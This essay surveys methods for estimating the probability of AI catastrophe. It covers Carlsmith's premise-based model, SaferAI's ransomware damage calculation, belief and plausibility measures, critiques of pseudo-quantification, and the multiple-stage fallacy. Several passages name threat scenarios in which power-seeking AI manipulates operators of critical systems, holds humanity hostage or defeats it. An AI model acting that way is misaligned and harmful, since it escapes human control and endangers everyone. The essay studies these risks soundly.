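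The user can also select the estimates of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The median of their totals was 9.15%, nearly twice Carlsmith's 5%. The median leaves out reviewers who declined to split the question into his premises, since they have no total, so it could be too high or too low for the whole group. The article also shows a total of 0.37%, but that comes from the slider positions on an example screen, not from the reviewers.

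A median does not show how much the reviewers differed, so the modellers fitted a curve to their answers for each premise. They converted each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. They then fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the log-odds and converted it back to probabilities, so every value lay between 0 and 1. For example, if three reviewers gave 20%, 50% and 80%, their log-odds would be about −1.39, 0 and 1.39. The fitted curve would be centred on 50%, with about two-thirds of it between 20% and 80%.

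This spread is meta-uncertainty, a range of possible values for a probability. To carry it into the total, the program draws a value from each of the six curves, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. With each curve centred on the reviewers' median answer, about 10% of the totals are above 17% and 5% are above 27%. It would be safer to treat these percentages as shares of an imaginary population resembling the reviewers, though the modellers interpreted them as the shares of experts who would give such totals. Widening the spread lowers the median total but barely changes the average.

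The calculation treats the six answers as unrelated, so a draw that is pessimistic about one premise is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Real people are often more consistent. Suppose one reviewer gives 80% for each of two premises and another gives 20% for each. Multiplying each reviewer's answers gives 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Drawing the answers independently would sometimes combine one reviewer's 80% with the other's 20%, and the average would fall to 25%. The modellers acknowledged that the answers were probably related, but they did not estimate how strongly.

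#### Weighing the steps against broader arguments

The model's arguments from analogy, labeled "the outside view," compare a prediction with similar cases instead of working through its steps. One compares advanced AI to a new species that might displace humans, as humans displaced other animals. Others concern the track record of past predictions about extinction, or of futurists in general. These track records can lower the estimate. For instance, people may mistake a warning of what will happen without countermeasures for a forecast, and so underestimate how hard others will work to prevent disaster.

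The user gives each group of arguments a credence from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). The total depends on how the user weights the groups. Suppose someone gets 9% from Carlsmith's steps and 2% from the comparisons. The weighted average would be 7.25% if the steps counted three times as much, and 5.5% if both counted equally. The fellows who discussed the model at the PIBBSS workshop recommended equal weights, which would have given the outside view more influence than it had by default. One reason they gave was that financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were close.

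Two people who agree about every premise can therefore get different totals because they trust step-by-step arguments to different degrees. The weights make that disagreement visible, but there is little evidence for choosing them. The modellers wrote that expected-utility calculations that combine such divergent opinions would be hard to defend as credible, although someone who has to decide can use the average. Their model therefore supports the decision argument less well than a single percentage might suggest.

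### From attack steps to annual losses

The decision argument is easier to put into practice where the harm is more familiar. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating how much damage AI might do over a year. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management. They had tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks, but intended it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well.

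It starts with scenarios that specify an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine with advice from cybersecurity experts. For each scenario, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They made separate estimates for attackers with and without AI.

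An invented ransomware scenario, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment, shows the calculation:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of entering the network | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of then gaining administrator rights | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of then encrypting the files | 25% | 25% |
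| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $22.5 million |

The damage grows by a factor of 2.25, because more frequent attempts and the better chance of gaining administrator rights each multiply it by 1.5. Defenders can see from this breakdown where AI makes the difference, which an expert's estimate of the total alone would not show.

The team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to link these factors to measurable properties of AI systems. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose about five for each factor. Experts then estimated the factor, assuming that a particular task was the hardest the AI could reliably solve. The team could interpolate between these estimates to get values for other levels of ability.

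The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert made estimates alone, discussed them with the others, and could then revise them. They gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and said how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. In SaferAI's trial, described in its 2026 post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, nine cybersecurity experts took part and superforecasters led the discussion. The trial covered one scenario, took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

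The team then fitted a curve to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every value from that expert's curves. This preserves consistent pessimism, which the Analytica model loses by drawing the six answers independently. The simulation produced a distribution of annual damage, which supports claims such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion a year". The distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average damage, but not the random variation that makes one year much worse than another. Murray and colleagues therefore warned that it probably understates the risk where rare events cause most of the harm, and recommended modelling those events separately.

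Even so, the simulation produced a result that a diagram could not have shown. Without AI, attackers against a small company failed more often at gaining administrator rights than at moving between computers on the network. With the best AI of late 2025, they failed more often at moving between computers. The diagram would include both steps in either case, but a defender deciding which to make harder would need the probabilities.

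There is some evidence that experts notice bad estimates. In one test, the team gave a cybersecurity reviewer 12 estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and the test could not show that the other nine estimates were right.

The team could not afford human experts for every scenario, so it also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged the answers. The averages were reasonably close to the human experts' probability estimates, but more conservative on quantities such as the number of attackers. Agreement with the human experts would not prove that they were right. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incidents, and it warned readers not to use the estimates directly for decisions without more validation.

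#### Comparing the result with a tolerable risk

A validated estimate could support a rule about how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, Murray and colleagues noted, American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would have to model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for use. Touzet and colleagues left the choice of limits to policymakers because it depends on how much risk a society will accept.

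Applying a limit on total risk would also require estimating how much of that risk each modelled scenario represents. Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 billion a year in damage from AI-assisted ransomware, and a developer models a scenario that it estimates accounts for a tenth of the damage. The limit for that scenario would be $100 million. If the scenario actually accounts for a fiftieth, the limit should be $20 million, and a system causing $50 million of damage would be under the first limit but over the second. SaferAI found this estimate hard to avoid, because experts could make credible estimates only for narrow scenarios, while a regulator needs a figure for the total risk.

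Touzet and her colleagues did not want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. In the five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can offer such guarantees when they understand how a design works, but today's AI systems are too opaque for that. Touzet's team also warned that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

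### Estimating the steps or the total

All of these models assume that estimating the steps is worth the trouble. But in a comment on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, Fabien suspected that cybersecurity experts would predict annual damage more accurately if they were given a description of an AI system and asked for the total. If an attack became very profitable, many more criminals would attempt it, and companies would improve their defences as losses grew. An expert could allow for both effects in a single estimate, but SaferAI's model treats the factors as independent and assumes that defences stay the same.

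SaferAI replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to answer, and that groups could agree on them more readily. Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and using the organiser's structure hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked for the total might be imagining different scenarios, so their estimates could differ even if they agreed about the facts.

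Both could be right, because Fabien's objection applies when the experts understand the scenario and reject the model's account of it, while SaferAI's applies when the question is vague. An organiser could tell which case applies by asking experts to explain their totals, which Fabien also favoured.

Whether to estimate the total directly or step by step depends partly on how errors combine. Suppose an expert who estimates the total directly is typically wrong by a factor of five. If the expert estimates six steps instead, and the errors are independent and equally large across steps, some will cancel out. The product will be more accurate than the direct estimate as long as the typical error on each step is less than a factor of about 1.9. If all six errors go in the same direction, the error on each step has to be below a factor of about 1.3, because 1.3 multiplied by itself six times is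 already 4.8. Estimating the steps therefore works best when mistakes about different steps have different causes, rather than a shared one such as a general tendency to fear the technology or to dismiss it.

How finely to split a question matters too. Murray and colleagues argued that an expert can answer a narrow question without juggling several factors at once, but that a list of specific steps will miss some routes a general estimate would have included. Experts may also imagine different ways of completing each step, so multiplying their answers can produce an estimate for an attack that none of them had in mind. The team therefore stopped splitting a step when splitting it further seemed likely to add more error than it removed, for instance when data already existed on how often the whole step succeeded.

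Some experimental evidence supports splitting an estimate into steps. SaferAI cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, which the textbook *Uncertain Judgments* gives as evidence that estimating components produces better judgements than estimating the overall distribution directly. SaferAI noted that the studies were old and might not apply to its models, and it was unsure whether better estimates of the steps would produce a better total. It had not compared the two approaches because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts. It hoped to do so, and to use the direct estimates to find where its steps were unrealistic.

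That would be a better test than either side's intuition, but only for harms that occur often enough to be counted. For an existential catastrophe, researchers can only compare the methods on other questions and hope that the result carries over. Carlsmith, for example, came to think his model's estimate of 5% was too low after comparing it with how worried he expected to be once the systems existed. Nothing has happened that could show whether that estimate or his later judgement was closer to the truth.

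Besides accuracy, estimating the steps has the advantage that policymakers can check them. If one is wrong, somebody can point to it, which isn't possible with a direct estimate. Karger thought that a policymaker would struggle to rely on a "black box number" from a group of forecasters, and would more easily use an analyst's account of the important mechanisms.

### Belief and plausibility

A probability can be a poor summary even when experts estimate it carefully. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguished randomness from ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). The roll of a die is random, but someone who has not seen all its faces is also ignorant of what is on them. He argued that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance, and that a single probability hides that ignorance.

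In his example, someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The other three may or may not have stars. How strongly should this person expect a star on the next roll?

- Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a star. Only one of the six faces certainly has one, so Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
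- Probability requires a guess about the unseen faces. If stars are as common on them as on the three known faces, the probability is 1/3, or about 33%.

The probability depends on the guess about the unseen faces. If each is as likely as not to have a star, the probability becomes 1/6 + (3/6 × 1/2), or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't change with the assumption, and the gap between them, 50 percentage points, is the share of the die that nobody has seen.

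For catastrophes, Lohn proposed recording three figures that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculated probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. An expert whose figures are 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. Another expert, whose figures are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, also gives 25% but has hardly any evidence either way.

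Lohn applied this to the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from a Belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe and 0.4995 against it, with 0.5 assigned to neither. The concerned group's 25% could come from 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but on these figures the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn presented this only as a mathematical possibility. He thought the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, given the reasons they gave.

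Converting an expert's statement into three figures can also change the result a great deal. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another 20%, and their evidence is independent. The combined result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
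| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so their combined evidence for it is stronger than either's alone. In the other rows, both put most of their weight on no catastrophe. The weight on which they agree is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, giving 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which raises Plausibility.

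Lohn acknowledged that having several rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results was an important weakness. He also said that experts might estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have less practice with them. His main aim was to describe and communicate the uncertainty better.

The method is also hard to use for decisions. The $10 billion programme was worth buying if the risk was above 0.1%. Lohn's figures for the concerned group give a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, which fall on either side of that threshold. So do the sceptics' figures, whose Plausibility is just over 50%. A cautious minister could buy the programme based on Plausibility, while one who demands evidence could reject it based on Belief. To decide, the government needs either a probability or a rule for how cautious to be without one.

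Lohn recommended that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as well as how probable it is. The extra answers matter most when the decision can wait. If two advisers both put the risk at 25%, but one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing, a minister who must decide today gets the same probability from both. If there is time to fund research first, the second adviser's estimate is much more likely to change.

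## The case that the models dress up guesses

Lohn's three figures would let a minister see how little an expert knows. Other critics doubt that the expert's figures should influence the minister at all. They argue that the inputs to an AI risk model are intuitions, that whoever chose the steps had a view about the answer, and that giving the result as a percentage hides both facts.

### Where the inputs come from

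Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, complained of speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They thought people forget to ask when the subject is AI because most published probabilities come from some method and readers assume all of them do.

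Narayanan and Kapoor knew of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

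Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. But the future of AI depends on technical progress and governments, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

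That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor called such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cited a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In the participants' written reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

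An explicit model partly answers this complaint, because Carlsmith's readers can at least see how he reached his total, but it doesn't supply the evidence that the forecasters lacked. Open Philanthropy warned Carlsmith's reviewers in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that some of the claims were imprecise, and it reasonably asked for only "a loose sense" of their views. But the median of their totals appears in a later model as 9.15%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how loose the inputs were.

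Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's record on other questions couldn't justify trusting her guess about extinction, even if skill carried over from one subject to another. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and their scores on those events differ very little. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, their average scores differ by on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth. Luck also moves the averages, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.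 Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

The minister's $10 billion programme is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%. He should buy it if the risk is 1% and reject it if the risk is one in a million, but he could not work out from any realistic track record which forecaster to believe.

The thought experiment shows that people could overestimate rare disasters without anyone noticing, but not that they do. To argue that they do, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the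 reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict what others may do, since a liberal government should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that experts communicate much by giving these numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would have used that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. In their account, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears.

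They did not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to private companies using the results. They accepted that a unique event can have a probability, and they supported forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant record on those. Lohn made a similar exception for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics.

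Aryeh Englander, a leader of the MTAIR project, replied in a comment under the essay. If the forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, he asked, how could they be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk? They had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to their policy advice, but it doesn't address their criticism of the numbers.

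Another commenter argued that a useful estimate of asteroid risk has to leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid. Otherwise, people who were sure of deflecting it would put the risk near zero and conclude that they needn't bother. AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because people build the systems and companies already try to make them controllable. A probability of catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. The commenter concluded that the probabilities are useless. This is a fair criticism of a single total, but it seems too strong for an influence diagram, in which the modeller can treat the effort as a decision and calculate the risk for each choice.

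### The multiple-stage fallacy

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the estimates are too high. Other critics object to step-by-step models because they think the totals are too low.

Five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%, and five at 90% give 59%. To express 90% confidence in the conclusion, a person would have to give each step about 98%, which many people are reluctant to do because it sounds overconfident about the future. With 24 steps, each would need about 99.6%. Dividing a prediction into enough steps can therefore make it look unlikely, even if no one has given a reason to doubt it.

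Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher well known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

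Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in August, since Trump surprised many people. The mistake is more likely in the figures for the later stages. Someone who has watched Trump pass four hard tests has learned that he is a stronger candidate than he seemed, and should raise the figures for the remaining two. It is difficult to imagine having learned this when filling in all six figures in advance.

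Yudkowsky identified three faults that tend to occur together when people estimate a probability in stages. They don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer probabilities near the middle. He advised against this style of reasoning altogether.

That advice goes too far. The chain rule of probability is a theorem, and one AI safety researcher mocked the belief that it is false as the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". He says the real errors are treating optional steps as required and conditioning badly, not multiplying the probabilities.

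Bringing a ladder, for example, is an optional step in a burglary. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the burglar brings one and, if he does, a 40% chance that an upstairs window is open, so he has a 12% chance of getting in that way. If there is also an independent 20% chance that the front door is unlocked, his total chance of getting in is about 30%. The 12% is correct for the ladder route but understates the chance of a burglary.

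A jar of sweets can illustrate bad conditioning. All the sweets are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Someone who gives each draw a one-in-three chance of being blue would put the chance that the first three are all blue at about 4%. The correct answer is 33%, because if the first sweet is blue, the others must be too. The chain rule gives this answer when the conditional probabilities are right, which here means one-third, 1 and 1.

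Carlsmith allowed for optional steps by calling his 5% estimate a lower bound, and he thought the routes it missed added only a point or two. Conditioning is the larger worry. He later raised the estimate, explaining that he hadn't properly imagined the systems existing, which is an example of a conditioning error.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% and called that figure "much too low". A later analyst of the reviews had to divide up Soares's probabilities to compare him with the other reviewers, so Soares apparently gave 95% for premises 2 and 3 together and another 95% for premises 4 to 6 together. Divided evenly, these become 97.5% for each of premises 2 and 3 and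 98.3% for each of premises 4 to 6. These higher figures make people uncomfortable, although they amount to the same opinion as 95% for each group.

The charge of committing the fallacy is also easy to misuse. Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and decided not to sign up. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work. Before building the model, he had set the probability at which he would sign up. He thought going through the steps was better than guessing at a large and uncertain question, partly because it guards against over-optimistic planning. A critic has to say which figure is wrong and why, because having several stages doesn't show that any of an estimate's figures is wrong.

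### Five stages and 2.6%

A recent dispute illustrates this criticism. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and divided its argument into five stages, each with a chance that things turn out well.

| Stage | Chance of escape | Chance that the danger continues | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
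| 2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3. Better methods of alignment succeed | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. Near-misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The systems cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone badly. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. His result was a 2.6% chance of losing the world to AI, which he thought was an insane level of risk, and he wanted much more done to prevent it.

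A MIRI researcher replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages isn't the same as doing it. Bentham's Bulldog gave alignment a 70% chance by default (stage 2), and another 70% chance if the default failed (stage 3). But if ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be hard, which should make success with better methods less likely. If the chance of failure at stage 3 were 60% instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%. If companies that had failed twice were also worse at responding to near-misses, so that the danger had a 70% chance of continuing at stage 4, the total would be 9.1%. These alternative figures are invented, and someone could defend the original ones, but the total depends heavily on how much a person revises the later estimates after each imagined failure.

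The researcher also listed routes that the five stages leave out. Even if most systems are aligned, a single hostile one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon, and people might gradually lose their influence without any attack. Someone might also use an obedient AI for mass murder. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it an 8% chance, three times his figure for misalignment.

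The dispute over stage 1 arises because the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the chance of a worldwide ban. MIRI campaigns for such a ban, and the researcher objected to treating the campaign's possible success as a reason to worry less. As in the asteroid problem, a person deciding whether to support a ban needs to know the risk without one, but the 2.6% is already lowered by the chance of a ban.

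### Conjunctive and disjunctive framing

Whoever builds a model also chooses whether disaster requires all of its conditions to hold or only one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts conjunctive models, such as Carlsmith's, with disjunctive ones, such as the one in a later essay by Soares. In a conjunctive model, every condition must hold, so the probability of disaster can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the probability can be no lower than that of the most likely one. The page calls both types simplifications because real disasters can combine them. For example, a disaster might occur if A and B both hold, or if C does.

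The reluctance to go above 80% lowers the estimated risk in one kind of model and raises it in the other. If catastrophe needs five things to go wrong and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 33%. If survival needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. Someone who answers 80% to every question therefore doubles their estimate of the risk if they are given the second list instead of the first.

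*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a MIRI researcher, gives a more extreme version as a warning. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 puts survival that year at 99%. Using the same figure for every year gives a 63% chance of extinction. Pessimists can make the same mistake when they list two dozen problems that engineers must solve at the first attempt. If one method solves many of the problems, treating them as independent overstates the difficulty, and the 24 steps are more like three or four.

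The choice between the framings depends partly on facts about the world. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, those who think survival requires many things to go right argue that any one of many developers could cause a catastrophe, and that much would have to happen to stop them all. Those who think catastrophe requires many things to go wrong reply that humanity has never met a complete list of safety conditions before surviving a threat, and that the first framing rules out muddling through. The modellers thought users should be uncertain about the framing itself, and suggested building a second model in which success requires several conditions to hold, then comparing the two in detail. They had not done so when they published, so users could change every probability in the model but could not enter one for whether its structure was right.

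They also described a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument for people who think his chain is too long. It merges the first two premises into a question about when advanced AI will arrive, keeps the premise about alignment, and merges the last three into the chance that a misaligned system takes over. Someone who thinks such a system could take over in many ways could estimate that chance directly, without picking one path.

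### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The argument about framing became mathematical in 2022, when Bates entered *Dissolving AI Risk* in a competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates claimed that the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and that the actual risk was more likely than not below 3%. The Future Fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would be a major change for it.

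Bates asked 42 readers of AI risk forums to estimate the probability of each step in Carlsmith's model. Treating their answers as exact gave a risk of about 19%. He then simulated 5,000 forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the picks. Just over half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave the 1.6%. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%. The geometric mean of the odds is lower because it gives very low probabilities far more influence. For 1% and 50%, for example, it corresponds to about 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%.

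The products are low because a high probability for one step can't make up for a low probability for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the product.

The effect also appears in the 2023 Analytica model. As the modellers gradually widened the range of values around each of Carlsmith's six figures, the median total fell from his 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. They concluded that being less sure of one's beliefs doesn't make the world safer.

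Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to each of two steps in a risk model, then admits that each figure could as easily be 10% or 90%.

| The two steps | Possible totals, equally likely | Median total | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exactly 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Each 10% or 90%, independently | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 9% | 25% |
| Both 10% or both 90% | 1%, 81% | 41% | 41% |

Giving each input an independent range of values cuts the median from 25% to 9% but does not change the mean, because most of the possible totals are now low and one is very high.

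The effect reverses if the two steps are safeguards and survival needs both. The median chance of survival falls to 9%, so the median risk rises from 75% to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%. Someone who reads the median could therefore conclude that uncertainty makes the world safer or more dangerous, depending on the wording of the steps. With a single probability for each step, the wording doesn't change the answer, as long as the probabilities are converted consistently.

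A decision-maker should use the mean risk, because the expected benefit of reducing the risk depends on it. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 2%, the minister's programme is worth exactly as much to him as if the risk were 1%. The fall in the median therefore gives him no reason to spend less.

Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. The fall in the median is informative there because the question is how likely we are to be alone, which can't be read off the mean number of civilisations. If there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has ten billion other civilisations and a 50% chance that it has none, the mean is five billion, but the chance that we are alone is still 50%. In the AI case, the quantity that varies is already a probability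 of the outcome, so averaging it gives the probability we want.

Bates told commenters that he cared less about the choice of average than about the spread, which any single figure hides. He wanted funders to prepare separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and to spend money finding out which one they are in. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%. But his "worlds" are mixtures of survey answers, and he acknowledged that they would be only as accurate as the people he had asked. If half of the mixtures are below 3%, that reflects disagreement among 42 forum readers and is weak evidence that the risk is probably below 3%.

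#### When the steps move together

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which does change the mean. If a person who is right to be pessimistic about one step is also likely to be right about the other, the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The modellers' formula accounts for the difference:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean product is 0.25. If they always match, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean product is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The gap is much larger with six such steps, where the mean product is 1.6% if they are independent and about 27% if they always match.

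Readers of Bates's essay noticed that his simulation treated each respondent's answers to different steps as independent. One imagined a respondent who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and about 94%, so trusting them equally gives 47%. Mixing their answers step by step usually produces a small number that represents neither view. A second reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers and comparing the results with the mixtures. When Bates did so, the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and his preferred average rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He thought a change of that size did not invalidate the method for a subject where people disagree by factors of ten or more. But mixing had removed nearly half of the risk from the ordinary mean, which is the average a funder should use.

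The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers also seem to move together. An analyst calculated the correlation between every pair of premises, and 13 of the 15 were positive. He warned against putting much weight on this because the 15 correlations are not independent, and he wondered whether he would have included them if they had not supported his argument. The 2023 model draws the six answers independently, so its simulated experts do not resemble the real ones well. The curve for the simulated population implies that half of all experts would put the risk below 1%, but the median of the reviewers' own totals was 9.15%.

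Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, made a related criticism of "linear" models in a commentary on a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, disaster happens only if every safety layer fails. With four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability of disaster would be about 6%. Grossi argued that someone with no reason to favour success or failure at each layer should end up with a higher probability than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. If the layers share a weakness, the failure of one makes the next more likely to fail.

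### Fitting the inputs to the total

If people already hold a number and adjust the steps until the product matches it, the steps explain nothing. This would be the most damaging version of the charge, but there is little evidence on whether people do this.

Bates asked survey respondents for both their overall estimate and their estimates for each step, and found that the two roughly agreed. He took this as a sign that the answers were consistent. But they would agree whether respondents multiplied the steps to get a total or started with a total and chose steps to fit. To tell which happened, researchers would have to ask for the total well before showing anyone the steps, and again afterwards. If working through the steps informs people's estimates, some of their totals should change.

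Bates and Carlsmith both clearly adjusted figures, and both said so. As a check on his survey, Bates took the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, set the chance of advanced AI to 100%, and multiplied the other odds by 1.5, which brought the total into line with the Future Fund's. He called this completely ad hoc and refused to present it as his main result. Carlsmith lowered one figure to compensate when he shortened his argument to three premises, and he later raised his total without first finding a fault in any premise.

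An absurd total is a good reason to look for a mistake in the steps, and Carlsmith found a general one in how he had been conditioning. But a person who rechecks the steps only when the total is surprising will stop as soon as it looks right, and the finished model will then agree with what he thought at the start. A reader who sees only the final figures can't tell how many times he went back. Kaufman partly guarded against this by fixing his threshold in advance, which kept him from moving it after he saw the answer but not from adjusting the steps.

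### The diagram as well as the number

People who value the models for locating disagreements might accept all of these criticisms and still keep the diagram, treating the total probability as a by-product. Much of the criticism, including the points about mean and median and the habit of avoiding probabilities like 98%, applies only to the numbers.

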